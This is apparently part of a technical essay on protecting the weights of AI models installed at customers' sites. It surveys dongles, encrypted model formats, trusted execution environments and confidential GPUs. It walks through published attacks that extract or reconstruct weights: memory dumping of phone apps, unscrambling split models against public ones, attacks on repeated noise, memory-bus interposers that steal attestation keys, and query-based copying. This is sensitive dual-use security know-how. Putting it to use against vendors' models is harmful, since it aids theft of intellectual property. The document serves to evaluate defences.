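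Running the model on the token would be slower still. A language model writes its answer in word fragments. (Engineers call these tokens as well, but here a token is always the device.) For each fragment, the model does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. If the token's chip managed 50 million operations a second, an assumed speed, one fragment would take

2 × 70,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 2,800 seconds

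or about 47 minutes. And because the weights don't fit in the token, the host would have to send them again for every fragment. An answer of 500 fragments, less than a page of text, would take more than nine months. A link a thousand times faster would cut each transfer to 47 seconds, but the calculation alone would still take 16 days.

The host can decrypt a large model quickly. Zhu and colleagues encrypted a model of about 65 GB, and an ordinary server processor decrypted and loaded it in 95 seconds. Most of the time they measured went to copying data. In a test with one 300 MB block of weights, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and at that rate decrypting 70 GB would take about 12 seconds. Vendors therefore have a strong practical reason to let the host decrypt the model, but doing so exposes the weights.

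### Why a model is easier to copy than a program

Blurry Box relies on some of a program's code running so rarely that a copy-and-paste attack takes a long time to produce a reliable copy.

An attacker can get nearly all the weights of a dense model, which uses the same weights for every input, from one run. The main exception is a table with a row of numbers for each text fragment in the vocabulary, since a run needs only the rows for the fragments that appear in it. But programs normally load the whole table with the other weights, so the attacker can copy them all without running the model.

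Some large models, called mixtures of experts, are less uniform. They divide many of their weights into groups, the experts, and use only a few groups for each fragment. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them at a time, all equally often. The chance that a particular expert is still unused after 200 fragments is

(120/128)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 400,000

Real models use some experts more than others, so a few might stay unused for longer. A vendor could in theory decrypt each expert only when the model uses it and add traps, as Blurry Box does. But the model may use any expert next, and loading experts only on demand would slow every answer, so the host usually keeps them all in memory.

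Encrypting parts of the file under different keys doesn't help either. *CryptoTensors*, a file format developed by researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities, gives each tensor, or block of weights, its own data key. The 65 GB model has 707 tensors. A master key encrypts all the data keys, so it serves the same purpose as the token's key, although the software gets it from a file or a remote key server. With separate keys, a program can decrypt only the tensors it needs, and a vendor can encrypt only the valuable ones. But a licensed customer needs all 707 to run the model, and the software keeps each one decrypted in memory.

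In fact, a licensed customer could probably make an unencrypted copy with the format's own software. Zhu and colleagues designed it to work like Safetensors, a popular format for model weights, and it writes an ordinary file unless the user asks for encryption. The attack would look roughly like this:

```
weights = load_file("encrypted_model")
save_file(weights, "plain_copy")
```

This doesn't contradict their security claims, which cover only an attacker who has the file but not the keys. A vendor could supply a closed program with no command for saving the weights, and a customer who wanted them would then have to copy them from memory.

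The customer could also leak the key instead of the weights. A 256-bit key is 64 hexadecimal characters, short enough to post in a forum, and all 707 keys of the larger model take up about 23 kB. Once one customer publishes the keys, everyone who downloaded the encrypted file can decrypt the model. Putting encrypted models on public download sites, which Zhu and colleagues suggest is safe, is therefore safe only until the keys leak. A vendor who expects leaks would do better to give the encrypted file only to customers.

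A stolen model is also easier to use than a stolen piece of a program. The Senselock and SmartProt attacker had to fit the missing code back into a program that expected a dongle. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) points out that a model is normally a self-contained file in one of a few standard formats, and the software for running such files is mostly open source. An attacker can read its source code to find the function that loads the model, then intercept the decrypted file there. The attacker can then run the model without the vendor's program and its license checks.

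They demonstrated part of this on SafetyCore, a Google service that detects nudity in images on Android phones. Google had stored the model unencrypted, so they found it by searching for the four letters that mark its file format. Its weights had been rounded to save space, so they could recover only approximations of the originals, but the reconstructed model behaved almost the same. An attacker who recovers weights imperfectly may therefore still have something worth selling, whereas a program with small random errors in its instructions would probably crash.

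### How often people extracted encrypted models

The best measurements come from phones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt the model.

The researchers built ModelXtractor to extract the encrypted models. It is deliberately simple and does only what owners could do on their own phones. It adds code to the running app and usually waits for the app to release a large block of memory. By then the app has decrypted the model, and most apps didn't erase it before releasing the memory. The tool recognizes a model by words that commonly appear in model files, such as "conv1", or by checking whether the block is the same size as the encrypted file.

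The researchers tried 82 apps. They never got the model to run in 53 of them, in many cases because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted 18 models from the other 29, which is 62%, although the paper gives 66%. App developers often bought models from the same suppliers, so extracting these 18 affected 347 apps. The researchers were still able to extract models that one app had encrypted several times, because the app had to remove every layer of encryption before it could use them.

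The phones had no dongles, so none of this tested a token. But ModelXtractor took the decrypted model and didn't need the key, so moving the key into a token wouldn't have stopped it.

Only about 4% of the Chinese apps in the study ran a model on the phone, and about two thirds of those encrypted it. Thales' technology chief Michael Zunke and his colleague Werner Dondl cite the study in *AI Security* when discussing how to protect models, but they wrongly say that about two thirds of trending Chinese apps used machine learning and were protected against copying.

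Later tools automated more of the work. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of this research, reports that DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. DeMistify writes scripts that control the running app and can also get around license checks. The 83% is for the whole sample, so it doesn't show how much difference encryption made.

According to the same review, however, advanced ways of extracting models from memory or through side channels often fail on real apps, even if they worked in the laboratory. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) agree in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses on phones, that stealing a model is "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and their own software to run the model.

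These obstacles matter most to a researcher whose tool has to work on hundreds of different apps. Someone who wants one valuable model can spend months studying the program that loads it. The models in *Mind Your Weight(s)* were also at most 20 MB, and many did tasks such as tracking faces. A 70 GB model would justify far more effort, and the customer usually has full control of the server it runs on. I know of no published test of outsiders trying to extract a large language model from a server protected by a dongle, so the phone studies are the closest evidence.

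### Which attackers a token stops

Huang and colleagues observe that attacks on a running model are practical for people who control the device, and much harder against somebody else's. The value of a token likewise depends on who the attacker is and what they can reach:

| Attacker | What they can reach | Does the token stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Thief who steals a disk or intercepts a shipment | The encrypted file | Yes |
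| Customer's colleague who copies the file to another computer | The encrypted file | Yes, unless they borrow the token |
| Thief who steals the server with the token attached | The encrypted file and the token | Only if the token also needs a password |
| Hacker who controls the running host | The decrypted weights | No |
| Dishonest customer, or an employee who administers the server | The token and the decrypted weights | No |
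| Vendor's employee with access to the original weights | The weights before encryption | No |

Keeping the key in a token protects the model very well if the disk is stolen, because a thief without the token would have to guess a 256-bit key or break AES. This is useful and inexpensive protection for a vendor who ships drives to many countries or a customer who throws old ones away. The vendor only has to ship the token separately from the drive.

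A hacker who breaks into the running host doesn't need to touch the token. Copying the 70 GB model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about an hour and a half, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic might notice. A hacker who already has the encrypted file can take just the 32-byte key, which is too small for any traffic limit to catch.

Insiders have very different levels of access. A warehouse worker who handles the drives is in the same position as an outside thief. An administrator at the customer's site can read the host's memory, even if the customer's managers are honest and have signed a strict contract. At the vendor, a hardware security module can keep employees from copying the master key, but it doesn't protect the copies of the weights that the vendor uses for training or its own service.

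A token also limits unlicensed starts, but less than it seems to, because the model needs it only while loading. A customer could start one server, unplug the token and move it to the next. If each start took 95 seconds, one token could start about 38 servers in an hour. The vendor can make the program check for the token while it runs, but the customer can patch out that presence check. A limit inside the token is stronger. If the token stops unwrapping the key after 100 starts or after the license expires, changing the program won't help a customer who has only the encrypted file. A customer who saved the decrypted weights while the license was valid can still use them.

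*AI, Machine Learning, and Python* suggests that a doctor could pay a fee for each prediction. Dondl and Zunke recommend limiting how many images a customer can classify in a given time, so that a competitor can't use the model to label its own training data. Both measures work only while the customer runs the model through the vendor's program.

The token is more useful for selling updates. Wibu-Systems proposes encrypting each new version of a model with a new key and selling it as a separate license. A pirate who has the old weights then can't decrypt the new version without another license. This gives the vendor some lasting income from a model that keeps improving, but a single paying customer can still leak each version.

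The risk from dishonest customers grows with the number of customers. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10% with 10 customers and about 87% with 200. A company that supplies a few closely supervised laboratories may reasonably accept that risk and use tokens to guard against thieves, but one that sells to hundreds of businesses needs something that hides the weights from the host's owner. It could also watermark each customer's copy by hiding a pattern in the weights or the model's behavior, though Zhu and colleagues note that a watermark can help detect a theft but cannot prevent it.

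## Running part of a model inside secure hardware

A token can't stop a customer from copying decrypted weights out of the host's memory. The vendor can prevent that only by hiding the weights while the model runs, as a code-executing dongle hides a function. Dongle chips are far too small to run a model, so researchers and vendors use trusted execution environments. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone set aside a protected area in a computer's or phone's main processor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

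A vendor can either put a small part of the model in a protected area of the main processor and run the heavy arithmetic on an ordinary GPU, or put the entire model on a GPU whose memory the machine's owner cannot access. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mature protection for GPUs exists mostly on recent Nvidia server chips. On phones and most PCs, a vendor who wants to use the GPU therefore has to split the model.

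Running everything in the main processor's protected area is simpler but very slow. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), ResNet18, a small image-recognition model, processed about 289 images a second on a desktop PC's unprotected GPU and fewer than 8 inside the processor's protected area (SGX). *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that full protection multiplied the running time of language models by 112.

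### What the exposed layers give away

Designers of the early splits had to guess which weights were worth hiding. Zhang and colleagues sorted the designs published from 2018 to 2023 into five kinds and attacked one of each. They assumed an attacker who controls everything outside the protected area and can have the model label a few images, less than 1% as many as it was trained on.

Companies often build a model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. The attacker can also download a public model of the same type, swap in the stolen weights that the GPU exposes, and keep the public weights everywhere else. The attacker then trains the combined model briefly on the labeled images.

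These are the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a test in which a model sorts pictures into 100 categories:

| Design | What the protected area holds | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 74.8% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 79.3% |
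| ShadowNet | The steps between layers, and the key to the scrambled weights outside | 78.5% |
| Full protection | Everything | 15.4% |

Hiding a fifth of the layers reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy by about two percentage points. Across three models and four sets of images, copies made from split models were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies of a fully protected model.

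The public model contains a readable version of the missing part, so it helps an attacker much as an earlier release of a program helps against AppOnChip. That version doesn't match the missing part exactly, but models still work with small errors.

The exposed layers also leaked information about the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular image had been used in training. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the attacker was right 68% to 84% of the time, depending on the design, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a leak would matter to a company that had trained its model on patients' records.

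Moving more of the model into the protected area makes theft harder, but it defeats the purpose of splitting the model. Four of the designs let the vendor choose how much to hide. To make theft as hard as under full protection, these designs had to do 82% to 95% of the arithmetic inside the protected area, on average. The share needed varied so much between models that a vendor would have to find it by experiment.

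Zhang and colleagues proposed a better split, TEESlice, which divides the model before training instead of after. The vendor leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that run in the protected area. The exposed weights are public, so the attacker learns nothing from them. On the same test, the stolen copy was only 10.9% accurate. The additions needed about 5% of the arithmetic on average, and the split ResNet18 ran six times as fast as the fully protected one. The split model's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, although the loss across all the tests was not statistically significant.

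TEESlice works only if the valuable part is a small addition to a public model. A company that trained all its weights privately has no public part to leave outside the secure hardware.

### Scrambling a layer, step by step

A vendor can also put scrambled weights on the GPU, so that the protected area holds only the secret needed to unscramble the results. ShadowNet and several later designs do this. It works because most of a model's layers multiply their input by columns of weights, and the effects of some changes to the columns are easy to undo in the results.

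Suppose a tiny layer has the columns (3, 1), (1, 4) and (−2, 2), and its input is (2, 1). For each column, the layer multiplies each number by the matching number in the input and adds the products. The correct output is (7, 6, −2).

1. The vendor multiplies the columns by the secret numbers 5, 10 and 2, which gives (15, 5), (10, 40) and (−4, 4).
2. The vendor shuffles them, so the GPU receives (10, 40), (−4, 4) and (15, 5).
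3. The protected area sends the input (2, 1) to the GPU.
4. The GPU returns (60, −4, 35).
5. The protected area divides these numbers by 10, 2 and 5 and restores the order, which gives (7, 6, −2).
6. The protected area performs the light steps that come between layers and sends the result to the next one.

The protected area avoids more work as the layer gets larger. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the GPU does almost 17 million multiplications for each word fragment, and the protected area does 4,096 divisions.

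### Why a public model undoes the scrambling

A column of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow. Multiplying the column by 5 makes the arrow longer, and shuffling the columns changes the order of the arrows, but neither changes an arrow's direction.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, found that fine-tuning hardly turns the arrows either. They used a distance that is 0 for two arrows pointing the same way and 1 for two at right angles. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from the public column it came from, while the next closest public column was 0.80 away.

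An attacker who has the public model can therefore tell which scrambled column is which. Suppose the public version of the tiny layer has the columns (3.1, 0.9), (1.1, 3.9) and (−1.9, 2.1). On the same measure, the scrambled column (15, 5) is 0.001 from (3.1, 0.9), 0.44 from (1.1, 3.9) and 1.40 from (−1.9, 2.1), so it matches the first. Matching every column this way undoes the shuffling. The attacker can then estimate the secret multipliers by comparing the lengths of the matched arrows.

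Wang and colleagues tried this attack on five scrambling schemes and four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The stolen copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies of a fully protected model, compared with 1.70 times for copies of a model with no protection.

### A repair and its failure

Wang and colleagues also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows. The vendor picks a secret column *v* and adds a different multiple of it to each column *w*:

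scrambled column = *p* × *w* + *q* × *v*

Suppose *v* is (1, 1). For the column (3, 1), with *p* = 5 and *q* = 4, the GPU receives (19, 9), and for the input (2, 1) it returns 47. The protected area multiplies the input by *v*, which gives 3, and recovers the right answer:

(47 − 4 × 3) / 5 = 7

It can use the same 3 for every column in the layer, so the extra work is small. In the paper's tests, ArrowCloak reduced the success of the paper's attack almost to the level seen under full protection.

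Liu and colleagues broke it the following year. Every column contains some multiple of the same *v*, which leaves a pattern that can be detected across the whole layer but not in any single column. An attacker can estimate and remove this pattern, then compare the arrows as before. The attack needs the public model but no answers from the protected one.

In tests on six combinations of model and task, the attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were favorable, was right 91.6% of the time. The stolen copy was right 91.9% of the time and agreed with the original on 99.5% of the reviews. The attack on BERT took less than 12 seconds.

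Wang and colleagues argued that unscrambling ArrowCloak was an instance of Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers rely on because nobody knows a fast way to solve it. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument suggests at most that someone who could solve Learning with Errors could break ArrowCloak. A proof of security would have to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Syncrosoft's inventors left a similar gap when they suggested that separating their merged machines might be NP-hard.

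A vendor could use several secret columns instead of one. Liu and colleagues measured what this would achieve on BERT:

| Secret columns | Work in the protected area, compared with running every layer there | Agreement between the copy and the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

A review is either favorable or not, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. But by then the protected area does as much arithmetic when using the GPU as it would running all the layers itself.

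### Noise that repeats

All these attacks need a public model to compare with. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that works without one, and so could also threaten a company that trained its own model from scratch.

It concerns the numbers that pass between the protected area and the GPU. Many designs hide them by adding random noise *m* to the input *x*. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W*, and the protected area subtracts the effect of the noise:

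(*x* + *m*)*W* − *mW* = *xW*

Calculating *mW* for fresh noise takes as much work as calculating *xW*, which was meant to be done outside the protected area. One shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors in advance, say ten, store their products with *W*, and mix them in new proportions each time.

But the mixtures are less random than they look. Any mixture of two arrows drawn on a sheet of paper is another arrow on the same sheet, and any mixture of ten stored vectors similarly stays within a space of at most ten dimensions. An attacker who has seen enough mixtures can filter out the noise and learn how the vendor shuffled the weights.

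Saini and colleagues tested this on a simulation of a design called TransLinkGuard. Recovering the secret order in one layer took about 6 minutes for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 101 minutes for one with 405 billion. At about 6 minutes a layer, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 word fragments a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

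Storing more noise vectors only made the attack take longer. Fresh noise would prevent the attack, but in their test on real SGX hardware it increased the wait for the first word of a reply from 3.6 seconds to 187. They attacked a version that used stored noise, not a commercial product, though they argue that any practical system of this kind would need that shortcut.

### Fast or secure

Newer schemes have followed the same pattern. LoRO, which Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, made a model take only 1.49 times as long to run, and in their tests a stolen copy was no better than one stolen from a fully protected model. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that LoRO, ArrowCloak and a third scheme, TSQP, all leave enough of the columns' original directions intact for an attacker to build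 an accurate copy.

Zhou and colleagues then added two new kinds of scrambling, which mix the columns with one another and also disturb the rows. On models with up to 1.5 billion weights, their attack then did no better on average than it would against full protection. But they tested the new defense only against the attack they already had, not one designed for it, and ArrowCloak had passed the same kind of test. They do not claim that the new defense is secure in general.

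*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, concludes that the existing schemes with real security guarantees are slow and the fast ones are insecure. The team had a reason to criticize them, since it was introducing its own scheme, but the published attacks support its conclusion. However, most of the experiments used small models. A vendor could also slow an attacker by keeping its scheme secret, but that would bring back the reliance on secret methods that Blurry Box's designers were trying to end.

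### Closing the whole accelerator

An accelerator that protects its own memory can run the whole model, so scrambling is unnecessary. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's first GPU with this feature, the H100, dates from 2023, and Google announced cloud machines with protected H100s in May 2025. The main processor also needs a protected area, because it loads the model and controls the GPU.

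The vendor must make sure that the decryption key goes only to such a machine. It does this through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. For the 70 GB model in the previous section, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The customer's machine starts the vendor's software in the protected area. The processor calculates a hash of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
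2. The vendor's key server sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the hash, the random number and a newly made public key with its attestation key, a secret that the chip maker can vouch for. The GPU signs a similar statement about itself.
4. The server checks the signatures and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model's data key with the new public key and sends it.
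6. The protected area unwraps the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

This is a challenge and response like the one Aura and Gollmann proposed for smart cards, but it also proves what the machine is running. If a customer patches the program to save the weights, its hash changes and the server does not send the key. With an ordinary token, the customer could patch the program freely.

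The slowdown should be much smaller than for a model in SGX, because the GPU does the arithmetic at its usual speed. The extra work is mostly encrypting the data that goes in and out. With a language model, that data is little more than text, apart from the weights, which the machine loads once.

### The customer with a screwdriver

These protections were meant for cloud computing, where a customer rents a machine and doesn't want its operator to read the data. The operator is a large company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose. When a vendor installs a model at a customer's site, the customer operates the machine and can open its case.

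In 2025 two teams of researchers showed what that allows. One developed Battering RAM, and the other developed WireTap and then extended it to newer memory as TEE.fail. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory:

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Cost of equipment | At most about $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
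| Protections broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What it does | Reads encrypted memory traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Reads encrypted memory traffic |

The costs come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), The Hacker News (2025) and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* had already described how to obtain confidential data from a spelling checker and another program running in SGX, but earlier estimates had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000.

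WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way the processors encrypt their memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an observer can recognize repeated values and gradually work out what they stand for. Both attacks obtained attestation keys this way. WireTap took 45 minutes to obtain one, according to SC Media.

A stolen attestation key is more useful than the contents of one machine's memory because its holder can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a protected one. TEE.fail showed that AI programs could run without any protection on Nvidia GPUs while the machine still passed the attestation check. This did not require breaking into the GPU's own memory. A customer who did the same could presumably get the vendor's server to send a model's decryption key, then copy the decrypted weights. The vendor could accept only machines it had registered,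 but a dishonest customer would have one to attack.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the core of the operating system. That requirement is a serious obstacle for a burglar or a data center technician, but a customer who owns the server normally has that control already.

Chip makers do not promise that their products will resist such attacks. In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack affects several generations of its Xeon server processors and said that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem, according to SC Media. Their position is reasonable for a guarded data center, but it is little help to a vendor whose customer might be the thief.

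According to SecurityWeek, the remedies the WireTap researchers suggested include encryption that gives different output each time it encrypts the same data, and faster memory connections, which would be harder to tap. Some of these would need new processors. For now, a vendor can put the server in a case that shuts the machine down when somebody opens it, as Cirrascale says its Gemini installations do. The protection then depends on sensors around the chip, as it did in the IBM 4758.

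A closed accelerator still stops more attackers than a token does. A hacker who takes over the host remotely can read the weights if only a token guards the key, but can't install an interposer. There are also software attacks on the protected areas. Unmitigated Risk lists one from 2024, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. Chip makers can counter some of these attacks with updates. There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing a commercial model with an interposer, but vendors have only recently begun offering models that run in secure hardware, and a thief would have little reason to announce the theft.

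### Copying the answers

However well the hardware hides the weights, the customer still has to receive answers, so an attacker can collect questions and answers and train another model on them. *MirageNet (2026)*, which proposes its own split design, describes this as the attack that remains once a model is protected.

Two answers were enough to reconstruct the beam formula. A model has far too many weights to be recovered that way, and an attacker gets only an approximate copy. Zhang and colleagues write that such attacks usually take tens of thousands of questions and give inaccurate results. Their attacker had far fewer, which is why the copy of the fully protected ResNet18 scored only 15.4% on CIFAR-100. On photographs of faces, the same method reached 45%, compared with 91% for the original. Those models returned only the name of a category, whereas a language model returns whole sentences,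 so each answer gives the attacker more to learn from.

At one question a second, an attacker could ask 30,000 in a little over eight hours. A vendor can enforce a question limit inside the protected area, where the customer can't patch it out. But a hospital or bank might ask 30,000 questions in a normal day, so a limit low enough to prevent copying would often be too low for the customer's normal work.
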